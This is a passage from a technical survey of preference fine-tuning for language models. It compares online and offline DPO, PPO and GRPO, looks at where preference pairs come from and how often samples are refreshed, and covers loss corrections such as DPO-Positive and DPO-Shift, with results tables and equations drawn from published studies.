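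$$P(\pi^*\succ\mu)\ \ge\ \tfrac12-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and a $\mu$ 5 nats from the starting policy, the right-hand side is zero, so the theory allows a policy much worse than $\mu$. A more practical difficulty is that data made up of pairs of excellent summaries shows which of the two is better, but contains no comparisons between an excellent summary and the ordinary ones that the policy currently writes.

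Response pairs close to the starting policy worked better. The researchers built one dataset by pairing responses from the starting policy with responses from the online policy after 800 updates. They built another by pairing responses from the online policy after 800 updates with its responses after 4,000. Both datasets contained strong contrasts, but only the first gave good results. The original dataset's results were also hard to improve on. The starting policy had learned to imitate all of that dataset's responses, preferred and rejected, so those pairs were close to it too.

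Another hypothesis was that offline policies perform poorly because their implicit rewards rank responses poorly. The offline policies ranked 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. The online policies ranked fewer than 50% correctly but wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate. None of the policies ranked pairs of its own samples significantly better than chance.

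These figures give reason not to judge a policy by its accuracy on held-out pairs, but they don't refute the idea that a separate reward model helps, because that idea concerns the model that supplies the labels. On samples from the online run, the separate preference model was considerably more accurate than either policy, though its accuracy declined as the samples moved away from the dataset. The preference model also read both responses together, which gave it an advantage over an ordinary reward model.

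Using larger policies narrowed the gap between online and offline training but did not close it. Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters, with the same preference model providing labels. On two of three tasks, training on the shuffled online data came much closer to online training as the policy grew. Training on the original dataset caught up more slowly, and it is unclear whether it would ever catch up fully.

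The study is limited by its use of T5 models that were not state-of-the-art even in 2024, a model in place of human judges, and prompts drawn only from the training split. IPO also behaves differently from DPO when labels are unanimous, although earlier work had found similar curves of quality against KL for the two losses. Tang and colleagues do not conclude that offline methods must always perform worse than online ones, since an offline algorithm is effectively online if its dataset is repeatedly refreshed.

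### Where the best responses lie

Whether fresh samples are worth their cost depends on how far the policy has to move. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied this by separating two features that the labels "online" and "offline" tend to blur:

| | Samples new responses from the policy | Uses only fixed data |
|---|---|---|
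| Pushes bad responses down | PPO, online DPO | DPO, IPO |
| Only raises good responses | Repeated training on the best of several samples | Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses |

The first experiments used an artificial problem in which a response is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward is a known average over its tokens. The reference policy rarely produced the best tokens in one version of the problem and often produced them in the other. For a fixed total number of samples, small batches from recent policies worked better than large batches that became outdated as the policy changed. Outdated batches did much less harm when the best tokens were already common.

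The next tests used language models and rewards based on response length, with a reward model fitted to preference pairs. When the reward favoured the shortest responses, which the reference policy rarely gave, PPO learned faster and reached a higher final reward with fresher samples. The effect was larger when most responses in the pairs were artificially short, so that the data no longer resembled the reference policy's output. When the reward favoured responses of average length, fresher samples made almost no difference.

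Pushing down the probability of bad responses followed the same pattern. In a fully offline comparison, DPO clearly beat supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses when short responses earned the reward, and the two tied when responses of average length did. In the token problem, adding an explicit downward push to training on the best samples closed its gap with IPO. The benefits of online sampling and the downward push also add up when short responses earn the reward. Online DPO, which uses both, beat offline DPO and PPO on those tests, and all the methods performed about equally on the test with average-length responses.

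As a rule, offline methods suffice when the reference policy already often gives the responses with the highest reward. The coverage ratio between the target policy and the reference policy is then small, and the theorems predict little benefit from new samples. The rule has exceptions, since online IPO still beat offline IPO on the token problem with common best tokens. It is also hard to apply, because a developer doesn't know in advance which responses have the highest reward. Tajwar and colleagues point out that human labels tend to favour responses much longer than usual, which suggests that the best responses in real preference data are often ones the reference policy rarely gives.

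Their explanation uses the two directions of KL divergence. Supervised training minimizes forward KL from a target, which heavily penalizes a policy for missing any good response, so the policy spreads its probability over all of them. Methods that sample from the policy minimize reverse KL, which lets it concentrate on a few good responses. Tajwar and colleagues prove this for on-policy methods and argue that offline DPO behaves similarly because it pushes down the probability of rejected responses.

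There is less evidence at full scale. With a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the AlpacaFarm data, two online algorithms achieved higher rewards when their samples were fresher. Offline DPO improved more than supervised fine-tuning did, both there and with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. The probability of the preferred responses fell in the Pythia run and rose in the Mistral run. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses come from models of different ability and are less alike. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of similar responses cause displacement.

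### PPO and DPO on safety and code

Xu and colleagues, whose theorem compares the solutions available to each method, also ran some of the most cited experiments on the subject. These experiments are closer to practice than those of Tang and colleagues but much less controlled.

The safety experiments used SafeRLHF, a dataset of question-and-answer pairs with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The table shows the share of Llama 2 7B's responses that were safe, and a helpfulness score relative to a model released with the dataset. "General" means the starting model was trained only on ordinary instructions, and "safe" means it was also trained on the dataset's safe responses.

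| Training | Starting model | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | General | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | General | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO | Safe | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO on filtered pairs | Safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO, one round on own samples | Safe | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO, four rounds on own samples | Safe | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | General | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO | Safe | 99.6% | 4.47 |

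DPO reached 55.4% and repeated DPO reached 99.9%, but the two runs started from different models, so the difference can't be attributed to new samples alone. Starting from the better model raised DPO's result on the dataset's pairs by 16.4 points, to 71.8%. From that same start, one round on the model's own samples reached 86.7%. This last comparison changes the labels as well as the responses, because a learned reward model labelled the new samples.

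Removing the pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe improved safety more than a round of sampling did, raising it to 95.8% without any new responses. Similarly, in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the damage came from pairs whose responses were of the same type.

Repeated DPO never matched PPO on helpfulness. All four of its rounds scored between −3.3 and −2.9, below single-round DPO from the same starting model, while PPO scored well above zero. This difference would not be visible from the safety rate alone. On Anthropic's dialogues, PPO's advantage was modest. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons with DPO and DPO's in 30%. Against repeated DPO, it preferred PPO's response in 36% and repeated DPO's in 28%.

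The gap was widest in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem and submits up to ten that pass the public tests. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems before preference training, 22.4% after PPO, 3.2% after repeated DPO and none after DPO. The DPO model had started to write meaningless fragments of code.

These results don't isolate the effect of online sampling, because PPO also received new labels throughout training from running the tests on every new program, whereas offline DPO had only the correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. New labels alone weren't enough to improve the model, however. On APPS, another programming dataset, repeated DPO also used test results on the model's own programs, but it still ended below the starting model. Part of this training was off-policy, since the preferred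 program came from the dataset when none of the model's five sampled programs for a problem was correct.

Tuning mattered even more. These are the results for the easiest APPS problems with the 34-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Problems solved within five attempts |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 38.6% |
| Repeated DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO with the baseline settings | 18.0% |
| PPO after three improvements | 44.4% |

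The improvements to PPO were larger batches, normalized estimates of how much better than expected each response was, and a reference policy slowly updated toward the trained one. Without them, PPO would have lost to repeated DPO. Even with them, PPO did not help the 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 30.0% of these problems before PPO and 29.4% after.

### Ten thousand new pairs against a hundred thousand old ones

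If online training uses data better, it should need fewer preference pairs. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this with Gemma 2B, measuring its win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo on a chat benchmark. The fine-tuned model scored 8.8% before DPO. Offline DPO raised this to 12.7% with 10,000 pairs and to 14.9% with 100,000. One round of DPO on 10,000 newly sampled pairs raised the 10,000-pair model's score to 14.6%.

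The fair comparison is therefore 20,000 pairs against 100,000. That would still be a fivefold reduction, but the evidence is suggestive at best. For each prompt, the model wrote five responses and an existing judge model picked the best and the worst, so the new pairs brought in outside judgments and stronger contrasts. The benchmark also has only 500 prompts, so each score has a sampling error of around 1.5 points.

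The gain did not extend to tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the average score stayed at 55.3 after online training. Yu and colleagues reason that the model is unlikely to learn anything new from pairs it wrote itself.

### How often the data need refreshing

By 2025 the practical question had shifted from whether to sample new responses to how often. Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, along with GRPO, an online method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and favours those scoring above the group's average. The mathematics columns show accuracy. AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o, test open-ended requests.

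| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

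Offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's improvement on each of the four tests. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates recovered nearly all of the rest. On open-ended requests, refreshing every 10 updates was enough for AlpacaEval but gave only about two thirds of the full gain on Arena-Hard. Refreshing every 5 updates came close to fully online training on Arena-Hard. Online DPO and GRPO each scored higher on some tests, so the choice between them mattered less than refreshing.

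The offline pairs came from the starting model, so the gap cannot be due to another model's responses. In the mathematics experiments, however, the online and semi-online runs replaced the reference policy at each refresh, while the offline run kept the original. Updating the reference lets a policy move further from the starting model for the same penalty, which may explain some of the gain. Lanchantin and colleagues found these updates important for stability, because responses could collapse to very short ones when the reference stayed fixed.

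The open-ended runs are the cleaner comparison because they all kept the same reference policy and used the same ready-made reward model. Online training still had more information, because this outside model scored responses that the starting model would rarely write. The reward model also gave higher scores to long responses, and the online policies learned to write them. AlpacaEval corrects for length, but probably not for every trait that the reward model scores highly.

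However, iterative training can have some advantage over offline training even without new information about the judges. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* reports that iterative DPO consistently beat offline DPO when the labels for iterative DPO came from a model fitted to the offline pairs.

The number of updates is a poor unit for comparing these results. The open-ended runs used 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so 100 updates meant about three passes over all the prompts with an outdated model. In mathematics, 100 updates covered 6,400 problems from a pool of more than 250,000. The learning rate also matters because it affects how far the policy moves between refreshes.

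The loss also changes how much staleness a run can stand. In the length tests of Tajwar and colleagues, PPO could take eight updates on each batch of samples without harm, because it discards samples that have become too unlike the current policy's output. Training on the best samples gained from a second update but suffered from many. Tests from 2026 on tasks with checkable answers disagree in a similar way:

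- *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and three reinforcement learning algorithms. Average accuracy fell with every algorithm as the number of updates per batch of samples rose from 4 to 16.
- *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposed a loss that doesn't weight samples by how probable they have become. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% whether the refresh came every 8 updates or every 128.

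*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) offers a reason for such differences. GRPO normally ignores further changes to a token's probability once that probability has moved more than about 20% from its value when the sample was taken. With old samples, many tokens cross this limit and useful updates are lost. Relaxing the limit restored fast early learning, but it also let through a small class of destabilizing updates, which lower the probability of responses that are no longer reasonably likely under both the policy that sampled them and the current one. Old samples were thus still useful for training, and the instability came from these downward updates, as the contrast between IPO and Best-of-2 on shuffled data had also suggested.

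For a model of around 8 billion parameters, a reasonable starting point is to refresh the samples every 5 to 10 updates for open-ended requests and every 10 to 100 for mathematics. Even the runs that tolerated 128 updates between refreshes drew new samples repeatedly, so they don't show that a dataset sampled once would do as well.

### When online training does not pay

A model can learn from its own samples only if some of them are good. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods across model sizes on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A model with 0.5 billion parameters solved 32.5% of the problems when trained with a version of GRPO, slightly fewer than with the best offline methods, and the training took 46 times as much compute. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 58.0% with the same version of GRPO, 54.4% with supervised fine-tuning and 49.8%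 with DPO. The paper's explanation is that only the larger model produced enough correct solutions for sampling and learning to reinforce each other. Data from other sources can help a weaker model because, as Zhao and colleagues note, they can contain behaviour the model doesn't yet produce reliably.

The improvements were also narrow. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by less than half a point on an average of three general reasoning tests. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO on everyday requests lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, and that training on everyday requests and math problems together avoided this drop.

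Sampling takes more compute when each response is a long piece of work. *OffSeeker* (2026) argues for offline DPO in research agents, which search for information over many steps. It has the fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, then pairs the two best attempts with the two worst, for a total of about 21,000 pairs. These offline data come from the policy that DPO starts from. In tests by Tang and colleagues, closeness to the starting policy was the property of a fixed dataset that helped most. Humanline, a method that keeps the data fixed and corrects the training, reportedly matches online results.

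## Studies and training reports on where the pairs come from

The *OffSeeker* dataset is fixed before DPO begins, but the model being trained wrote every attempt in it. Researchers can test how much the source of the responses matters by changing only who writes them and keeping the DPO loss and the prompts the same.

### Building pairs from a model's own responses

Developers can generate a batch of on-policy pairs before training, so they don't need to call a judge during the run. They can also mix the batch with pairs from other models, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes.

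The usual procedure is to sample several responses to each prompt, score them, pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one, and train. For another round, developers repeat these steps with the new model. Each step can be done in different ways, as four recipes show. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs made from a model's own responses with public pairs. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) trains models in several European languages. *OffSeeker* trains research agents, and *Tulu 3* (2024) documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

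| Recipe | Responses per prompt | Scorer | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 2 from the current policy | A small preference model | The winner | The loser |
| *CROCO* | 64 from the starting policy | A reward model | The highest score | The score nearest to two standard deviations below the mean |
| *OffSeeker* | Several attempts by the fine-tuned model | A language model | Each of the top two | Each of the bottom two |
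| *Tulu 3* | 4 from a pool of models, with the fine-tuned model as one author on some prompts | GPT-4o, rating four qualities | The highest average rating | A random lower-rated one |

The number of samples limits how different the two responses can be. If scores follow a bell curve, two random samples differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. In a *CROCO* pair, the best of 64 samples lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response about 2 below, a gap of roughly 4.3. The rejected response is one of the worst of the 64, and about a third of the time it is the very worst. This contrast matters because pairs of near-identical responses can cause displacement, even when the model wrote both.

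The choice of judge may matter less. *Tulu 3* tested five language models as judges on the same 10,000 prompts and responses, and the models trained on their judgments had average scores ranging only from 56.6 to 57.3.

### One comparison, opposite results

Sun and colleagues built a second dataset from the prompts in UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many language models, by having the model being trained answer each prompt twice. They labelled both datasets with the same preference model, PairRM, so the datasets differed in the source of their responses but not in the labeller. They then trained each policy for two rounds, using one of the two kinds of pairs in each round.

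Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had preference training, while Zephyr-7B and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 had had only supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and the change, in percentage points, from one further round. The boundary score is the share of comparisons in which the policy's own responses beat UltraFeedback's.

| Model | Earlier round | Win rate before | Change with UltraFeedback pairs | Change with own pairs | Boundary score |
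|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3 | UltraFeedback | 27.7% | +0.1 | +12.8 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3 | Own pairs | 34.0% | +2.3 | +10.5 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr | None | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 | 0.40 |
| Zephyr | UltraFeedback | 20.8% | +3.0 | +12.5 | 0.66 |
| Zephyr | Own pairs | 13.7% | +8.5 | +5.5 | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | None | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 | 0.23 |
| Phi-2 | UltraFeedback | 6.0% | +0.5 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
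| Phi-2 | Own pairs | 4.2% | +1.5 | +1.3 | 0.23 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own pairs as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained 0.4 times as much from its own pairs. After a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's results looked like Llama-3's. Phi-2 always did slightly better with UltraFeedback, but each individual difference is weak evidence because a win rate near 5% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a sampling error of almost a point.

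### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, *preference injection*, the model rarely writes anything the judge would rate highly, so it learns little from comparisons between its own responses and needs diverse pairs. In the second, *preference fine-tuning*, it can already produce good responses and benefits most from high-quality pairs. They measure a pair's diversity by the difference in log-probability between its two responses.

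To separate the effects of these properties from that of authorship, they trained Zephyr on a third dataset, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written both responses. GPT-4 Turbo preferred these responses to UltraFeedback's preferred ones 58.8% of the time after correcting for length, but the two responses in each pair were less diverse. The new pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points at the start and by 8.6 points after a round of training on UltraFeedback, compared with 5.6 and 12.5 points for Zephyr's own pairs. Pairs from a different model followed much the same pattern as Zephyr's own, which is good evidence that authorship alone doesn't explain the results.

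Repetition may explain part of the pattern. The paper describes only one set of UltraFeedback pairs, so a second round on UltraFeedback apparently reuses pairs the model has already trained on. Consistent with this, UltraFeedback helped Llama-3 and Zephyr less after a round on UltraFeedback than after a round on their own pairs. But repetition can't explain why Zephyr's own pairs became more than twice as useful after it had trained on UltraFeedback.

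Length may explain some of that change. Zephyr's answers averaged 824 characters at first and 1,903 after a round of training on UltraFeedback. A model can't learn from two very short answers that a fuller one would be better than both, so "injection" could largely mean learning to write complete answers.

The theory yields a practical test for choosing the next dataset. For each of 2,000 held-out prompts, the test takes two responses from the current policy and two from the outside dataset. A judge compares each policy response with each outside response. If the outside responses win more often, the developer trains on the outside pairs, and otherwise on the policy's own. The paper's formula for the boundary score gives the outside responses' share of wins, but its decision rule only works with the policy's share. The test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO over the dataset.

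This rule picked the better dataset in eight of the nine rows. It failed for Zephyr after a round on its own pairs, where PairRM gave the policy's responses 58% of the wins but UltraFeedback helped more. GPT-4 Turbo gave those responses only 46% after a correction for length, so the mistake may come from PairRM. The rule also picked correctly in all six cases with two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. With the SLiC loss, it failed seriously only once, when training Llama-3 on its own pairs after a round on UltraFeedback cut the model's win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

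A cruder rule, based on the win rate before the round, fits the DPO results even better. In all fifteen cases, own pairs worked better if that rate was above 20%, and outside pairs worked better if it was below 14%. This cutoff was found by looking at the results, whereas Sun and colleagues derived theirs beforehand. Still, it suggests that the evidence supports a gradual increase in how much models gain from their own responses as they get stronger, more than it supports two distinct stages. Sun and colleagues call the stages a simplified abstraction of a continuous process.

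The test also measures only quality, although according to the theory a weak model needs diversity. Llama-3's responses were better than UltraFeedback's, so they should easily beat the original Zephyr's responses and, under the rule, be the better choice for training. But they helped Zephyr no more than its own pairs did.

### Weaker and stronger outside authors

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude more firmly in favour of training on a model's own responses. They trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on pairs of its own responses, then repeated the procedure with pairs written by aya-3B. The table shows the changes in average score on tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning when the training data covered all seven languages.

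| Author of the pairs | Danish | German | English | Spanish | French | Italian | Dutch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −1.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| aya-3B | +1.7 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | +0.2 |

The pairs from aya-3B raised scores by at most 1.7 points, in Danish, where they helped more than EuroLLM's own pairs. EuroLLM's own pairs did better in five of the seven languages, but their average advantage across all seven was only about 0.2 points. The difference was clearest in training on Italian alone, where EuroLLM's own pairs raised scores by 3.6 points and aya-3B's lowered them by 0.5. The researchers attribute the gap to authorship, not quality. However, aya-3B was the only outside author and is a smaller model with lower scores, so the experiment changed both authorship and quality.

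*InCo-DPO* (2025) compared pairs generated by the model being trained with pairs from outside models of 70 or 72 billion parameters. The trained model still always scored higher with its own pairs, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of prompts, it scored 67.7 with its own pairs and 67.4 with pairs from Qwen2.5-72B. The choice of outside model could make a much larger difference. On UltraFeedback prompts, the trained model scored 65.9 with pairs from Llama 3.3 70B, 65.8 with pairs from Qwen2.5-72B and 57.2 with pairs from Athene-70B. A method that combined the model's own responses with outside responses did better than either source alone.

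In mathematics, a preferred solution can be correct whether it comes from the model or an outside source, which removes one difference in quality between the two sources. An early study, *3D-Properties* (2024), compared different combinations of the model's own solutions and outside solutions on the MATH dataset. Accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower when the preferred solution came from the dataset and the rejected one from the model than when the model wrote both. One possible reason is that DPO can separate the solutions in a mixed pair by style, which doesn't indicate whether the mathematics is right.

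*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) proposes that on-policy data help mainly on tasks with objectively right answers and make little difference on open-ended ones. It reports support for this hypothesis from experiments that used DPO throughout and varied only the source of the data. But the hypothesis can't hold everywhere, because Sun and colleagues found differences of about 10 points on open-ended requests, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the samples brought larger gains on open-ended requests than in mathematics.

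### When better samples carry more information

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* gives a theory of when it helps to select the preferred response from several samples. In its simplified model, a prompt is a list of numbers $x$, and the correct response is the number $w^*\!\cdot x$. The policy samples its response from a normal distribution with mean $w\cdot x$ and standard deviation $s$. The reward is minus the squared distance from the correct response.

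In ordinary sampling, both responses in a pair are random draws from the policy. In *best-of-K* sampling, the policy draws $K$ responses, and the one with the highest reward meets one further random draw. The paper compares how much information a pair carries about $w$, using Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. For a given prompt,

$$\frac{\text{information with best-of-}K}{\text{information with ordinary sampling}}=\frac{1+\eta}{2}$$

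where $\eta$ is the average squared distance of the selected response from the centre of the policy's curve, in units of $s^2$.

Suppose the policy's centre is three standard deviations from the correct response. If $K$ is large enough for some sample to land near that response, $\eta$ is about 9 and each best-of-K pair carries five times as much information as an ordinary pair. With $K=10$, the best sample is only about 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, and each pair carries about 1.9 times as much. If the centre is already correct, $\eta$ is at most 0.5, and best-of-K pairs carry only 50% to 75% as much information as ordinary ones.

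Selection therefore helps most when the policy is far from the target but can still produce responses close to it. A weak model may not produce such a response in any practical number of samples. This fits Zephyr's first round, where responses from other models helped more than its own.

The paper also tested selection on the 8-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model, taken before its preference training. One run used the original UltraFeedback pairs. A second replaced each preferred response with the best of the model's own samples, and a third trained the second model further on new samples from that model. The second model beat the first in 52.7% of comparisons, and the third beat the first in 58.6%. The third model also had an extra round of training, so better samples may explain only part of its lead.

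### The argument from vanishing gradients

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, give a mathematical reason to avoid outside responses. Every DPO update includes the weight $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. They reason that if the reference policy almost never gives the preferred response, then

$$\hat r_w=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\to\infty,$$

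so the weight goes to zero and the pair teaches nothing.

Training starts with $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the numerator shrinks along with the denominator, whereas in the argument only the denominator shrinks. At that point the ratio is 1, the implicit reward is 0 and the weight is one half, whether the response has a probability of $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-500}$. The other factor in the update, the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, doesn't vanish for unlikely responses either. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, which is largest for improbable tokens.

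Very unlikely responses do cause a related problem later in training. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response starts at a probability of $10^{-39}$, and the rejected response's probability stays the same. Once training has multiplied the preferred response's probability by $10^{22}$, its implicit reward is about 5 and the weight has fallen to 0.6%. The pair then contributes almost nothing to further updates, although the preferred response's probability is still only $10^{-17}$ and the model will practically never write it.

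As evidence of a mismatch, Zhang, Li and colleagues report the difference between the starting model's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. It averaged −58.5 for pairs with human corrections, and 12.4 and 45.6 for their own two kinds of pairs. They had also discarded pairs whose difference fell outside a chosen range, which may explain part of the contrast. A negative difference doesn't reduce the weight of the first DPO update, because DPO measures changes from the reference policy.

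The method is for models that answer questions about images. For one kind of pair, the model writes the preferred response after seeing an extra close-up of the relevant region, and the rejected response after seeing the image with that region partly erased. DPO then trains the model on this pair with the original image as input. No judge is needed, because the response written with the better view is the preferred one. Although the model writes both responses, neither is a sample from its policy given the original image. The close-up gives the model information it would otherwise have missed.

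On POPE, a test for objects that a model wrongly reports seeing, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 85.1 before training, 86.4 after DPO on human-corrected pairs and 87.4 after P²-DPO. P²-DPO also adds a second loss term. Without that term it scored 86.2, slightly below DPO on human-corrected pairs, but it still beat DPO on three other hallucination tests. The self-generated pairs therefore seem useful, but the vanishing-gradient argument doesn't explain why.

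Developers who have only outside pairs can fine-tune on the preferred responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues advised. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tried this with a dataset built for a different family of models. Plain DPO converged slowly, and adding the fine-tuning step made the updates steadier. The paper attributes the slow convergence to unstable gradients rather than vanishing ones.

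### Own responses without online training

*OffSeeker* shows why a developer might want a fixed dataset to include the model's own responses. In a trial of online reinforcement learning for its research agent, 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees and took 20 to 30 minutes each. DPO on the agent's stored attempts required no further searches and raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

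Most of the agent's skill came from supervised fine-tuning before DPO, on 33,000 successful attempts, mostly by proprietary models. The model thus trained first on other models' responses and then on its own, the order that also gave Zephyr its highest win rate. *OffSeeker* reports no DPO run on another model's attempts, so its gains can't be attributed to the use of the model's own attempts.

The *OffSeeker* results also leave unclear how much online training would have added. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of web research in Chinese, DPO raised *OffSeeker*'s score from 24.2 to 26.6. With online reinforcement learning, a 30-billion-parameter agent in the same comparison table rose from 28.3 to 44.1, while a 9-billion-parameter agent fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

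Zhang, Basirat and Elliott compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks. Offline training gained about 0.6 points, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. They suspect that the policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases. They call the result only suggestive. The online run sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of 64 and covered one language.

### What published recipes can show

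Training reports describe what developers did at full scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, describes six rounds of training after pretraining. In each round, DPO used only the latest batches of preference data, while the reward model used all of them. This makes sense if old comparisons still show what people prefer but contain responses that the current policy no longer produces. Annotators could also edit responses, so humans partly wrote some of the preferred ones. For tool use, annotators edited a response when both options had major problems. The report is good evidence of what Meta thought worked, but weaker evidence of how much the fresh responses contributed.

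*Tulu 3* compares two kinds of preference pairs built from the same prompts: pairs written entirely by other models, and pairs in which the starting model wrote one of the two responses. Including the starting model's own responses raised the average score. The report calls these pairs "strictly on-policy", although another model wrote the other response in each. In the final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model, the part labelled on-policy supplied only 19,444 of 271,409 pairs, or 7%, so a good model can evidently be trained on preference data written mostly by other models.

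Some recipes use no responses from the model being trained. As Zhang, Basirat and Elliott summarize it, the *delta learning hypothesis* of Geng and colleagues (2025) holds that improvement depends on the gap in quality between the two responses, which developers can control by having a larger and a smaller outside model write them. A strong model could then improve by training on two mediocre responses, as in Song and colleagues' example, where training on a comparison of two responses raised the probability of a better third one.

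*What Matters in Data for DPO?* emphasizes the quality of the preferred response. The two views are hard to tell apart in most data, because improving the preferred response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one. A cleaner test would make both responses worse by the same amount. If the gap is what matters, DPO should work about as well as before.

Final recipes can't settle such disputes, because developers change the prompts, the models that write the responses, the judge and the training settings together. *Tulu 3*'s best dataset outperformed UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Its developers suggest that the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses were mostly weaker than the 70-billion-parameter model, but *Tulu 3*'s dataset was also several times bigger and used different prompts.

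Training settings can reverse a ranking of datasets. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, the 70-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model scored 72.7 with an earlier dataset and 71.1 with the final one. At $2\times10^{-7}$, it scored 71.2 with the earlier dataset and 74.4 with the final one. Developers who had tried only the higher rate would have kept the earlier dataset and missed the highest score.

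## Tests of corrections that keep the dataset fixed

A developer who can't collect more preference pairs can still change the loss, the reference policy or the way the trained model generates text. Each change targets a suspected cause of the gap between offline training and its theoretical optimum, so it also tests whether that cause matters. If a change removes the suspected cause but the responses don't improve, the cause was probably harmless in that run. If the responses do improve, missing information about the judges' preferences can't have been the whole problem, because the pairs are the same.

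### Supporting the preferred response

Likelihood displacement suggests an obvious repair, which is to stop the preferred response from losing probability. With $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, three losses attempt this:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Supervised term:}\quad & -\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\\
\text{DPO-Positive:}\quad & -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\lambda\max(0,-\hat r_w)\big)\\
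\text{DPO-Shift:}\quad & -\log\sigma(\hat r_w-f\,\hat r_l),\qquad 0<f<1
\end{aligned}$$

The first correction adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response. The second is DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024). It adds a penalty when the trained model gives the preferred response a lower probability than the reference model does. The third, from *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), weakens the downward push on the rejected response.

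The Paris example with one labelled pair shows how much each loss rules out. The table compares three policies at $\beta=0.1$. The near policy mostly recommends Notre-Dame, the far policy mostly repeats "Paris", and the collapsed policy repeats "Paris" 99.9% of the time and gives the rejected response almost no probability.

| Loss | Near policy | Far policy | Collapsed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
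| DPO | 0.589 | 0.589 | 0.007 |
| With supervised term, $\alpha=1$ | 0.715 | 2.997 | 6.915 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=5$ | 0.589 | 1.055 | 0.139 |
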